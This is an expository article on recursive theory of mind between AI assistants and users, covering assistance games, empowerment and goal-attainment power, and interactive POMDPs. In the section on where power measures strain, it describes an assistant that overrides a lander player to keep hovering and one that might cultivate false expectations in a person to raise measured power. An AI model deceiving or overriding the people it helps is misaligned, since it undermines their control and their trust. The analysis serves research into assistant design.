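# Recursive theory of mind between an AI assistant and the person it helps

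## The person, the assistant and what each believes about the other

Theory of mind is the ability to represent another's beliefs, goals and likely actions. It becomes recursive when those beliefs are themselves about a mind, as when one party considers what the other expects of it. The idea comes from psychology and game theory. It matters for AI assistants because people form expectations about an assistant and act on them, so help designed to leave a person more capable has to account for how she sees the helper as well as what she wants. When each side holds a theory of the other's mind and revises it from feedback, researchers call this mutual theory of mind. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) traces the term to work by Wang and Goel.

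Many programmers write comments, the notes in a program that the computer ignores, only after the code works, for whoever reads it next. When they have an assistant that completes their code, they start writing comments first, as requests to the assistant. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers use GitHub Copilot, an early assistant of this kind. Fifteen of them wrote at least one comment as a prompt. One said that comments for Copilot were "not the kind of comments I would use to document my code", and several deleted such comments after using them. In *Cracking CodeWhisperer*, Javahar, Budhrani and colleagues (2025) found the same difference among two groups of ten students using Amazon's tool. The students explained the code in comments for themselves but used command words such as "Create" or "Write" in comments for the tool.

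Counting comments gives weaker evidence than watching people write them. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 243 programmers to work with autocomplete, a chat assistant or neither. The autocomplete group's code gained 0.85 comments on average, against 0.41 for the group with no assistant. Programmers may have written some of the extra comments to prompt the model, but the model may have written others, since language models tend to comment their own code heavily. Assistants have since gone from completing lines to carrying out whole tasks, and people now write instructions for them in separate files. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 such files from 1,925 software projects.

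### Policies, goals and beliefs

A policy is a rule that specifies what a party does in each situation, or the probability of each action. A goal is what the person is trying to bring about. A belief, in this literature, is a set of probabilities over things a party cannot see directly, and the word does not imply inner experience. Bayes' rule determines how much those probabilities should change when the party observes what somebody does.

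*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) reproduces an anecdote from a public post. A programmer began a function called "eval_polynomial", and Copilot filled in code that evaluated a polynomial. The programmer wanted Horner's method, which rearranges the sum to save multiplications, so they deleted the code and typed "eval_polynomial_horner" instead. Copilot then produced Horner's method with one small error.

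Copilot need not do any explicit sums of this kind, but an idealised assistant would, and some invented numbers show how. Suppose it starts out undecided, at 50% that she wants Horner's method and 50% that any working version will do. Suppose also that programmers who want the method put its name in the function's name 60% of the time, and that the others do so 2% of the time. Bayes' rule weights each goal by the chance that it would have led to the observed action, then rescales. After the longer name,

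$$P(\text{Horner} \mid \text{name}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.02} \approx 0.97.$$

After the bare name the same calculation gives $0.2/(0.2+0.49)$, or about 29%.

The 60% in this calculation is an assumption about her policy, which depends on what she thinks of the assistant. Once she has learned that names steer the completions, she might include the word 95% of the time when she wants the method. The bare name would then leave only a 5% chance that she wants it. Asking which method she prefers might be worthwhile at 29% but would mostly be a nuisance at 5%, even though she typed the same characters in both cases. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) make the general point in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that how an assistant's belief should change depends on the person's entire policy as well as the action she took. They add that the assistant's belief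 matters to her because it may affect what the assistant does next.

### The assistance game

The standard formal model of this situation is the assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the name under which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined it. It has these parts:

- a set of states $s$ that the world can be in, and a rule giving the probability of the next state from the present state and both parties' actions;
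- a set of actions $a^P$ for the person and another set $a^A$ for the assistant;
- a set of possible goals $\theta$, one of which holds throughout the game and is visible only to the person;
- a reward $R(s, a^P, a^A; \theta)$ that both parties receive;
- a starting distribution over states and goals, known to both, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less.

For a code assistant, the state can be the program text so far, as in the model that Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, use. The assistant proposes text; the person accepts or rejects it and types on, or stops. The hidden goal could be a set of tests that the finished program should pass, an example from Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*. The two parties do well to the extent that their policies $\pi^P$ and $\pi^A$ together produce a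 high expected total reward:

$$J(\pi^P, \pi^A) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^P_t, a^A_t; \theta)\right].$$

Her policy can use $\theta$. The assistant's policy can use only what it has observed.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) reduces each round to two moves. The person's policy turns her goal $\theta$ into an action, the assistant's policy turns that action into one of its own, and both receive the reward $r(\pi^P(\theta), \pi^A(\pi^P(\theta)); \theta)$. Her action affects the reward directly and also through the assistant's response, since it is the assistant's only clue to $\theta$ in that round. The shared reward thus gives her a reason to act pedagogically, choosing actions that reveal her goal, and gives the assistant a reason to learn, without a separate bonus for either.

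An earlier model by Fern and colleagues also hid the goal from the helper, but it treated the person as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled her as a player who makes her own choices, which a theory of how she responds to the assistant requires. Their definition has two limits. It treats goals as fixed, so nothing the assistant does can change what she wants. Its optimal pair of policies is also the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly in advance, before she learned her goal. A programmer who opens an editor hasn't coordinated with her assistant, so she has to guess its policy and its designers have to guess hers.

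### First-order and second-order theory of mind

First-order theory of mind represents what another party thinks, wants or knows about the world. For example, the assistant infers that the person wants Horner's method. Second-order theory of mind represents what another party thinks about someone's mental state, which can be the reasoner's own. For example, the assistant infers that the person thinks the assistant already knows which method she wants. *Logic in the Lab* (Verbrugge, 2013) gives the general rule that reasoning of each order models reasoning of the order below. Level-k models, which count the steps of such reasoning, and interactive POMDPs, which include a model of the other party in their description of the situation, both build on this rule.

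*Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018) retells a classic test of second-order reasoning by Perner and Wimmer. John and Mary hear that an ice cream van will stay in the park all afternoon, and Mary goes home. The ice cream man then tells John that he is moving to the church. On the way he meets Mary and tells her too, but John does not know this. Children are asked where John thinks Mary will go for ice cream. The correct answer is the park, and Perner and Wimmer found that children of six and seven could give it.

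Like John, a person can be wrong about what an assistant knows. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, built an artificial learner for the reverse problem, in which a human teacher may overestimate what the learner has understood. The teacher conveys a hidden rule by sorting cards. The learner tracks its own beliefs about the rule and estimates what the teacher thinks those beliefs are. When the two differ, it can reply that the teacher seems to want it to know that the rule concerns shape, but that another feature is still possible. A learner that tracked only the rule could report its uncertainty, but could not notice that the teacher had misjudged what it knew.

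### Empowerment

An assistance game scores help by the person's hidden goal. Empowerment scores it without any goal, by how much influence her actions could have. Formally it is a channel capacity, the most information, in bits, that her actions can carry about the states that follow:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s), \qquad I(A; S' \mid s) = H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s).$$

$A$ is her action or sequence of actions, $S'$ is the later state, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The mutual information $I$ is how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $S'$. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions she could use to choose $A$.

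Suppose her actions lead reliably to $k$ distinct outcomes. Knowing the action then determines the outcome, so $H(S' \mid A, s) = 0$ and the information equals $H(S' \mid s)$. This entropy is at most $\log_2 k$, which it reaches when all $k$ outcomes are equally likely. She can make them equally likely by picking one action for each outcome and choosing among those actions uniformly. Her empowerment is therefore $\log_2 k$ bits, which is one bit for two outcomes and three bits for eight. A second action with the same result adds nothing. Unreliability reduces empowerment. For example, if she has two buttons for two results and the assistant delivers the wrong one 11% of the time, her empowerment falls from one bit to about half a bit.

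Raising a person's empowerment appeals to designers because the assistant doesn't have to guess her goal correctly. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) simulated a person hemmed in by four blocks that only the assistant could move. When the assistant inferred her goal from two candidates, both wrong, she reached her goal in only 55% of trials, because the assistant sometimes pushed a block onto the spot she wanted to reach. When the assistant raised her empowerment instead, she succeeded every time, though she took more steps on average. Inferring the goal also never failed when the list of candidates was short and included her goal, and it was quicker.

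In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) calculate the effect of each of the person's actions by averaging over what the assistant might do, so a change in the assistant's policy can change her empowerment even if nothing else changes. The calculation does not use her beliefs. The distribution $p(a)$ that maximises empowerment is used to score her situation, not to predict how she will act. An editor with eight reliable commands gives her three bits of empowerment even if she has heard of only two of them. Goal-attainment power, which counts the goals she would reach given what she believes and does, can be much lower.

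### Who adapts to whom

Much research on assistance treats one party as fixed, and often the assistant learns about a person who does not change. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft by finding the best response to a fixed model of human play. For simplicity, they let the person's policy depend only on the current state and her goal, so the modeled person cannot change how she plays after an hour with the assistant. The assistant still substantially reduced the number of building actions that real participants needed. Ellis and colleagues trained their code assistant on programs that people had already written, so those people could not react to its suggestions.

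In other cases the person learns about a fixed assistant, as the programmer did when she discovered that a function's name affected the completion. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted creative work, calls this partner modelling, in which people develop, through repeated use, a sense of what an AI system can do and how it is likely to respond. According to the paper, this knowledge mostly helps people get the output they want and does less to help them judge it.

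Recursive theory of mind is needed when the person and the assistant co-adapt, each changing because the other does. Records of last month's behaviour then describe a person responding to last month's assistant. Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind*, tested whether designing for such a person improves results. Ten participants each had a target word in mind, and an AI tried to find it by asking whether other words were relevant. One version of the AI treated every answer as a plain report of relevance. The other assumed that the participant had a model of the AI and chose answers partly to steer its next question. Participants did noticeably better with the second version, and the difference became statistically significant after 12 questions. The study was small, and its instructions told people to help the AI, which encourages steering.

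*NestRL* (2026) gives each modelled person an explicit rule for adapting to the robot and a convention she follows, such as a preferred recipe in a shared kitchen. The paper acknowledges that real people may adapt without reasoning about the robot's reasoning.

### What changes in the person

Saying that a person has adapted can mean that her beliefs, strategy, skills or goals have changed, and some of these can change without the others. In the polynomial case, the programmer's belief changed when she concluded that the assistant responds to names, and her strategy changed when she typed a different name. Neither change made her better at writing Horner's method herself, and her goal stayed the same.

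Barke and colleagues recorded a case of strategy improving without skill. A participant who had used Copilot to work with unfamiliar programming libraries reported using them effectively but understanding them no better than before. Goals are just as easy to misread. A student in Javahar and colleagues' study accepted a suggested comment about printing a favourite colour, then deleted most of it and kept the opening words to start a different request. In a log of accepted suggestions, this would have appeared as a success for the assistant, although the student had only used the suggestion as a quick way to type "Write a program".

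Beliefs and strategy matter most for recursive theory of mind because the person adjusts them when she forms a view of her helper. That view can spread even if it is mistaken. More than 60,000 software projects have adopted AGENTS.md, a common format for instruction files, according to *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026). Yet Gloaguen (2026) found in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* that such files do not generally raise coding agents' task completion rate, and that they increase the cost of running the agents by over 20%. The agents followed the instructions well, but the project overviews, which model providers recommend, did not help.

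## How a person's power depends on her beliefs about the assistant

Suppose a person faces two closed doors and two unmarked buttons, and she can press one button once. An assistant opens the left door if she presses the left button and the right door if she presses the right one. Her empowerment, or channel capacity, is one bit whether she knows which button opens which door, has no idea, or is sure of the reverse. The formula measures how much someone who knew the pairing could learn from her press about which door opens, but not whether she can choose the button that opens the door she wants.

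An assistant that maximises channel capacity therefore has a reason to add a third button and door but no reason to label the first two. Researchers have since revised the measure to better reflect what the person actually does and, more recently, what she expects.

### The person as part of the environment

Du and colleagues published the first method to assist real people by raising their empowerment, AvE, in 2020. They used a Markov decision process, which models one decision-maker in a world that responds with fixed probabilities. In AvE the decision-maker is the assistant. The person has a goal and a policy, but the assistant knows neither, so Du and colleagues put the effects of her actions into the transition function, the rule that produces the next state:

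$$(s^P_{t+1}, s^A_{t+1}) = \mathcal{P}\big((s^P_t, s^A_t),\, a^A_t\big).$$

Here $s^P$ and $s^A$ are the states of the person and the assistant, and $a^A$ is the assistant's action. The person's own action does not appear, so if she changed her strategy because the assistant had become more useful, the model could represent this only as a change in how the world works.

The assistant's reward is any general reward for the task, such as one for avoiding collisions, plus a weight times the person's empowerment. The assistant estimates her empowerment by simulating sequences of actions she could take and measuring how varied the end states are. Each sequence is fixed in advance, so she can't react to events along the way.

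Their gridworld is a simulated room of square cells, where blocks hemmed the person in. She stood either in the centre, with one block on each side, or in a corner behind two blocks. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which she reached her goal and, in brackets, the mean number of steps in the successful trials.

| What the assistant did | Person in the corner | Person in the centre |
|---|---|---|
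| Inferred her goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Inferred her goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Inferred her goal with every cell as a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Raised her empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

After the assistant pushed a block onto her goal, the person waited beside it. This gave the assistant no further evidence, so the trial ran until it timed out after 1,000 steps. A real person might have walked away and back again to show where she wanted to go, but the simulated person only moved greedily towards her goal.

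Du and colleagues also recruited 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a craft down between two flags. An assistant shared the controls and received the craft's position and motion and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the flags' location. Calculating empowerment during play would have taken too long, so the assistant earned a bonus for reaching states from which ten random flights ended in widely spread positions. Each participant played 50 rounds with this assistant and 50 with one trained without the bonus. They landed 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it.

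With the bonus, the assistant had learned to steady the craft. Players' comments suggest that they gave up some sideways control for this stability, and that most of them learned to work with it. People were adapting to the assistant, but its reward contained no term for this. On average, players also felt more in control, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of survey questions.

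### From possible actions to actual ones

Random flights include many that no player would choose. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the best possible distribution of actions with the person's own policy. They call the result effective empowerment:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi^P, \pi^A) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a^P_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\right],$$

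where $s^+$ is the state at a randomly chosen later time. Neural networks learn how likely each later state is given her action, and how likely it is when her action is left out of account. The assistant earns reward to the extent that the first probability exceeds the second, which happens when her action made a difference.

Myers and colleagues' assistant worked in larger settings than AvE could handle. In one kitchen layout from the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, it scored 91 with a simulated partner that imitated human play. The same partner scored 5 with AvE and 69 with an assistant that acted at random. Myers and colleagues did not test their assistant with real people.

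They also proved a link between effective empowerment and reward. Suppose that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, that she can eventually reach any state, and that she tends to choose actions that serve her goal. Then, over a long enough horizon,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J,$$

where $J$ is her average reward over those goals and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better action. Raising effective empowerment thus raises a floor under her average reward.

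Effective empowerment relies heavily on the assumption that she favours actions that serve her goal, which she can do only if she roughly knows what they do. This assumption fails for the person who has the two buttons backwards. If she wants the left and right doors equally often, she presses each button half the time, and each press determines which door opens. Her effective empowerment for that press is one bit, the same as if she knew the wiring, yet she never gets the door she wants. Her beliefs can still affect the measure, which would fall to zero if she thought the buttons were dead and never touched them. But because it depends on how varied and consequential her actions are, it can be high even when she is mistaken about what they do.

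Ellis and colleagues adapted effective empowerment to language models in a method called Empower, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They start from the observation that a person typing what anyone could have predicted has little influence on how the program turns out. The assistant should write that text for her and stop where a real choice begins. To build training examples, Ellis and colleagues cut a program at a random point and keep the longest continuation $x$ for which

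$$-\log_2 \hat{\pi}(x \mid \text{program so far}) < \eta.$$

The language model $\hat{\pi}$ stands in for the person's policy. With $\eta = 4$, the threshold used in the study with people, the continuation must have a probability above 1 in 16. If the model gave every token (a word or part of a word) a 90% chance, the continuation could be up to 26 tokens long, but a single token with a 5% chance would end it.

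Ellis and colleagues' summary for general readers describes the training text as what the model "is confident every human would write". That calculation doesn't include any one programmer's opinion of the assistant, so the threshold is the same whether she checks each suggestion closely or accepts them on trust. Although the method is meant for human writing, another language model, Gemma 3, wrote the programs used for training in these experiments.

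Eighteen programmers compared Empower with the same model before this training, which was limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant was which. Most of the programmers (78%) said they would rather use Empower. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, against 6.2% for the alternative, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. Empower also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, and they were about half as long. People may have preferred Empower because it stopped at decisions, or only because its suggestions were fewer and shorter. Empower solved more problems than a ten-token version of the untrained model when both worked with a simulated programmer, but the full study did not offer people that version.

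Neither method represents what the person believes about the assistant. Both also score only the person being helped. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) found that help scored this way reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of generated gridworlds, depending on the conditions.

### Counting the goals she would reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, build power out of goals. A goal $g$ is any set of states that the person might want the world to be in. The assistant does not try to find out which goal she has. It works out, for each possible goal, how well she would do if she had it. This is her goal-attainment capability:

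$$C^g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g,\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a final state outside } g,\\ \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \pi^P(g),\, \pi^A}\big[C^g(s')\big] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$C$ is the probability that she reaches the goal, discounted by $\gamma$ for each step of delay. The expectation combines $\pi^P(g)$, how she would act if she wanted $g$, with $\pi^A$, the assistant's actual policy. Her beliefs about the assistant shape how she would act. If her actions don't work well with the assistant's, $C$ is low however willing the assistant is to help.

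Her individual power, which is the goal-attainment power of this literature, adds up these capabilities:

$$I_P(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C^g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

The subscript distinguishes this measure from mutual information. Someone who can reach any of $k$ goals for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. The logarithm follows from requiring that her power over two unrelated matters add up. The exponent $\zeta$, which must exceed 1, gives more weight to goals she can reach reliably. With $\zeta = 1$, four goals that she reaches half the time would count as much as two that she reaches for certain. With $\zeta = 2$, the four goals contribute half as much to the sum as the two certain ones.

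Heitzig and Potham favour $\zeta = 2$ for its symmetry. Suppose one of $k$ outcomes occurs at random, whatever she does, and each outcome is one possible goal. The formula then gives $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$. With $\zeta = 2$ this is $-\log_2 k$, the negative of the value for complete control. This symmetry doesn't establish how much people value reliability. The form of $C$ is also partly a choice of convenience, because their axioms allow several forms and they take the simplest.

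Power and channel capacity are closely related when the person makes no mistakes. For a single choice, with one goal per outcome and $\zeta = 1$, Heitzig and Potham prove that $I_P$ is at least as large as channel capacity if she always takes the action most likely to reach her goal. If she makes mistakes, the inequality can fail. Heitzig and Potham model a person who is more likely to pick the right option than any one of the others, but who errs more often as the number of options grows. Her power peaks at about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$ options, where $\beta$ again measures how reliably she chooses. With $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, the peak is at about 19 options. Going from 19 options to 100 would raise channel capacity from 4.2 to 6.6 bits but reduce her power from 2.4 to 1.5.

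### What she expects the assistant to do

The person's power depends on how the model fills in $\pi^P(g)$. Heitzig and Potham assume, in a footnote, that people adapt their behaviour to what they have observed the assistant do. They do not assume that people play a best response to the assistant's policy, because people cannot observe that policy.

Formally, the person's policy depends on the state and her goal but not on the assistant's policy, $\pi^A$. The assistant's past behaviour can affect her only through the present state. In the two-button example, the state would have to include her experience, so that facing the doors for the first time and facing them after a successful press yesterday are different states. If the assistant silently swapped the buttons overnight, she would press the same button as yesterday and get the wrong door. Her power would drop as soon as the buttons were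 swapped, but her behaviour would change only after she got the wrong door.

Their earlier version had made her much more suspicious. In Heitzig and Potham (2025), *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, she judges each of her actions by the worst response that the assistant has not yet ruled out:

$$Q(s, g, a^P) = \min_{a^A \in \mathcal{A}^A(s)} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[U(s', g) + \gamma V(s', g)\big].$$

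$U$ is 1 if the next state attains the goal and 0 otherwise, $V$ is the value she expects from then on, and $\mathcal{A}^A(s)$ is the set of actions still open to the assistant. Only a binding commitment removes an action from that set. Her pessimism guides what she does, but the calculation of her power uses what the assistant would actually do. Heitzig and Potham write that the assumption that she expects the worst is "not for realism". It gives the assistant a reason to make commitments. In 2026, they derive a similar incentive for a fully rational person without this assumption.

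The two versions differ when a trustworthy assistant has promised nothing. Suppose it has matched the buttons to the doors a hundred times. The 2026 assumption allows the person to have learned the pattern. In the 2025 version, leaving aside any habits the modeller adds, either button might still fail her, so both look equally bad and she picks at random. The 2025 version has a practical advantage, because the assistant can calculate her policy before choosing its own. The 2026 version needs a model of how people learn from an assistant's behaviour, which Heitzig and Potham take as given.

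Little evidence supports either version. The 2025 paper reports five training runs in a gridworld where a locked door blocked a simulated person. In all five, the assistant learned to fetch the key, open the door and step out of the way, although it had no information about her goal. The 2026 paper contains proofs but no experiments.

### The two buttons again

Suppose the possible goals are "stay", "left" and "right", with $\zeta = 2$ and no discounting. "Stay" is included because Heitzig and Potham require every state, including the present one, to satisfy at least one possible goal. She has already attained "stay", so its capability is always 1. The capabilities of "left" and "right" depend on what she believes about the assistant.

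| Her belief | $C$ for stay | $C$ for left | $C$ for right | Sum of squares | Power | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows which button is which | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
| Has no idea and guesses | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1.5 | 0.58 bits | 1 bit |
| Is sure of the wrong mapping | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The assistant behaves identically in all three rows. Power in the top row is higher than channel capacity because power includes "stay", while capacity is calculated from only the two presses. Counting "press nothing" as a third action would raise capacity to 1.58 bits in every row, and capacity would still not depend on her beliefs. Without "stay", the guesser's power would be −1 bit, and the mistaken person's would be the logarithm of zero, which is undefined.

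Labeling the buttons would raise the guesser's power by one bit and that of the person who had them backwards by 1.58 bits. These values assume that each person gets only one press. If they could try again after seeing the wrong door open, both would learn the mapping and reach their goals on the second attempt, and with no discounting their power would be 1.58 bits from the start. A false belief therefore reduces a person's power most when she can't discover it in time.

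The measure depends on a person's beliefs only through the actions they lead to. If she always presses the button she thinks is more likely to work, she does equally well whether she slightly favors the correct mapping or is certain of it. Slightly favoring the wrong mapping is likewise as bad for her as being certain of it.

### Where the measure strains

Some goals require giving up options. In the Lunar Lander study, Du and colleagues found that if the empowerment bonus had too much weight, the assistant overrode the player and hovered, because a craft in the air has more room to move than one on the ground. Myers and colleagues give the more familiar example of a couple who have a child and can no longer travel as freely. No assistant should obstruct them for that reason.

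Goal-attainment power handles part of this problem. Suppose the player of a hovering craft has nine possible goals: landing at any of eight sites, or staying aloft. If the assistant would let her land wherever she chose, her capability for each goal is 1 and she has $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits. If it would keep her in the air, she can only attain the goal of staying aloft and has 0 bits, even though the craft has as much room to move as before. But she also has 0 bits once she has landed, so an assistant that maximises her power over time gains from delaying the landing. Heitzig and Potham expect such an assistant to ask for confirmation before an irreversible step and then obey, because a choice that it never carried out would not count towards her power. In their example, where the person makes a mistake 10% of the time, the assistant asks once.

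Treating all goals equally is harder to defend. Together with staying aloft, nine sites that she reaches 90% of the time give her 3.05 bits of power, while eight that she is certain to reach give her 3.17. The assistant could therefore raise her power by closing the ninth site, which may be the one where she wants to land. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the assistant learns which goals are likely and weights the sum accordingly. That would protect the ninth site if the assistant learned that she wanted it, but it would bring back the goal inference that these methods are meant to avoid.

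A false belief can also increase her power. Suppose any press works, but when she knows this, she presses carelessly and hits the wrong button 20% of the time. Her capabilities for the two doors are then 0.8, and her power is $\log_2(1 + 2 \times 0.64) = 1.19$ bits. If she wrongly thinks that one bad press will break the mechanism, she checks every time and never slips, so her power is 1.58 bits. Her measured power is therefore higher if the assistant leaves her deceived, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their assistant might even cultivate false expectations. Her mistake might hurt her later at another door where she needs to act quickly, but the calculation would include that harm only if the assistant's model of the world contained the other door.

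Finally, she may not realise that she has any help. If she thinks the buttons are decoration and never presses them, her power is 0 bits, although the channel capacity is still one bit. If she forces the doors by hand and succeeds half the time, her power is 0.58 bits, the same as it would be without an assistant. Under the 2026 assumption, this mistake is hard to correct because she learns from what she sees the assistant do, and an assistant that waits for her to press a button never does anything she can observe. The 2025 version would let the assistant commit to answering the buttons, but it assumes that she notices the commitment. To raise her power, the assistant would first have to do something she can see, such as opening a door while she watches.

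## Beliefs about beliefs, and how deep they go

An assistant that opens a door while a doubtful person watches is acting on an estimate of what she believes about it. Such estimates can build on one another, as they do for the programmer and Horner's method:

1. She wants Horner's method, or any working version will do.
2. The assistant gives some probability to her wanting Horner's method.
3. She has a guess about that probability. If she thinks her other files have already given her preference away, she won't bother to type the method's name.
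4. The assistant estimates her guess. If it thinks she takes her preference to be obvious, it won't treat a bare function name as a sign that she wants something else.
5. She may doubt that the assistant will be so generous, and type the name after all.

The list of beliefs about beliefs has no natural end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, called this an "infinite regress in reciprocal expectations". He thought it was the main reason game theory had made so little progress with players who do not know each other's aims. In full, each player's beliefs are an endless series of probability distributions, each over the distributions the other player might hold at the order below.

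### Two ways to stop

Harsanyi replaced the series of beliefs about beliefs with a single probability distribution. In his model, chance first settles everything the players are unsure about, including how much each of them knows. Each player then sees only part of the result, but both know the odds.

For example, suppose the programmer wants Horner's method half the time. Her other files give the assistant a hint about whether she does, and the hint is correct 80% of the time. She knows her goal but not the hint, and the assistant knows only the hint.

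| | Hint points to Horner | Hint points away |
|---|---|---|
| She wants Horner's method | 40% | 10% |
| Any version will do | 10% | 40% |

Beliefs of every order follow from these four numbers. After seeing a hint towards Horner's method, the assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that she wants it. If she does want it, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant's estimate is 80% and a 20% chance that it is 20%. The assistant, having seen the hint, thinks there is an 80% chance that she holds this view and a 20% chance that she holds it with the two probabilities swapped. The calculation can continue indefinitely using only the table. In the assistance game, both parties likewise know the starting distribution over goals.

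The table fixes what the parties believe about the goal and the hint, but not what they will do. To predict that, theorists usually look for an equilibrium. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) splits equilibrium into two assumptions, that players respond rationally to their beliefs and that their beliefs about each other's strategies are correct. The second assumption ends the regress, because once each party correctly expects the other's policy, further reasoning doesn't change what either believes or does.

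It is a strong assumption to make about someone who has just installed an assistant. A game can also have several equilibria. The programmer could put method names in function names and the assistant could look for them there, or they could both use comments. Either convention works if both follow it, and the definition of an equilibrium gives no reason to expect one over the other. It also doesn't specify what the assistant should do if the programmer breaks the convention. Kets (2014), in *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information*, notes that the standard framework treats players as if they reasoned to infinite depth, and extends Harsanyi's approach to players who reason to a finite depth.

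The other way to end the regress is to cut it off after a fixed number of steps.

### A model inside a model

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, describes one decision-maker who cannot see the state of the world directly. The decision-maker assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these probabilities after each observation. The model treats other people's behaviour only as noise in how the world changes, much as AvE treated the person's behaviour.

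Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, a paper first published in 2005, moved the other party into the state. In their interactive POMDP, the assistant is uncertain about a pair: the physical state $s$ and a model $m$ of the person. Her model can include her goal, what she is able to do and observe, and her own beliefs. The finitely nested version builds these models from the bottom up. A level-0 party has beliefs only about the physical state. A level-1 party has beliefs about the physical state and about level-0 models of the other. In general,

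$$IS_\ell = S \times M_{\ell-1},$$

where $IS_\ell$ is the set of interactive states at level $\ell$, $S$ is the set of physical states and $M_{\ell-1}$ is the set of models of the other party up to one level down. A level-2 assistant therefore has second-order theory of mind.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that neither party can see the other's model or change it directly. The assistant can change what she believes only by doing something she can observe. After the assistant takes action $a^A$ and observes $o$, its new belief is

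$$b'(s', m') \propto \sum_{s,\,m} b(s,m) \sum_{a^P} P(a^P \mid m)\; T(s' \mid s, a^P, a^A)\; O(o \mid s', a^P, a^A)\; P(m' \mid m, s', a^P, a^A).$$

For each model of her, the assistant predicts her action $a^P$, then what that action does to the world ($T$), then how likely its own observation would be ($O$). Apart from predicting her action, these are the steps of an ordinary POMDP. The last factor, which is new, is the probability that she fits model $m'$ instead of $m$ after making her own observation.

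An invented example shows one such update at level 2. The programmer, at level 1, considers two kinds of level-0 assistant, one that uses the words in a function's name to choose a method and one that ignores them. She includes the method's name in the function's name only if she wants Horner's method and thinks it at least 50% likely that her assistant uses names. The assistant starts with equal probabilities on four models of her. She types the function's name without a method, and as she finishes, the assistant shows a note saying that adding a method's name will select that method. She thinks an assistant that uses names would show this note 80% of the time, and one that ignores them 10% of the time.

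| Her goal | Her belief that it uses names | Probability at the start | Name she would type | Probability after the bare name | Her belief after the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horner's method | 90% | 25% | Longer | 0% | – |
| Horner's method | 20% | 25% | Bare | 33% | 67% |
| Any version | 90% | 25% | Bare | 33% | 99% |
| Any version | 20% | 25% | Bare | 33% | 67% |

The bare name rules out the first row and leaves a one in three chance that she wants Horner's method. For each remaining row, the assistant works out how the note would change her mind. Someone who started at 20% moves to $0.16/(0.16+0.08)$, or 67%. That is above her threshold, so if she wanted Horner's method she would go back and lengthen the name. If she leaves the name unchanged, the chance that she wants Horner's method falls from one in three to zero, and the assistant can conclude that any version will do. A level-1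 assistant would miss this because its model of her doesn't include her opinion of the assistant, which is what the note changes.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi tested how much one level of modelling helps. In their game, two players each choose between opening one of two doors and listening. One door hides a tiger and the other a prize, and a player who listens hears a growl from the tiger's side 85% of the time. If either player opens a door, the tiger's position becomes random again, so each player has reason to predict the other. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared a level-1 player with one that treated the other's actions as noise, with a fixed 10% chance of opening each door. With one decision, the two did equally well. With three, the level-1 player did better, partly because it could track what the other had probably heard. In one example, it predicted with 97% confidence that the other would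 listen next, while the noise model's estimate stayed at 80%.

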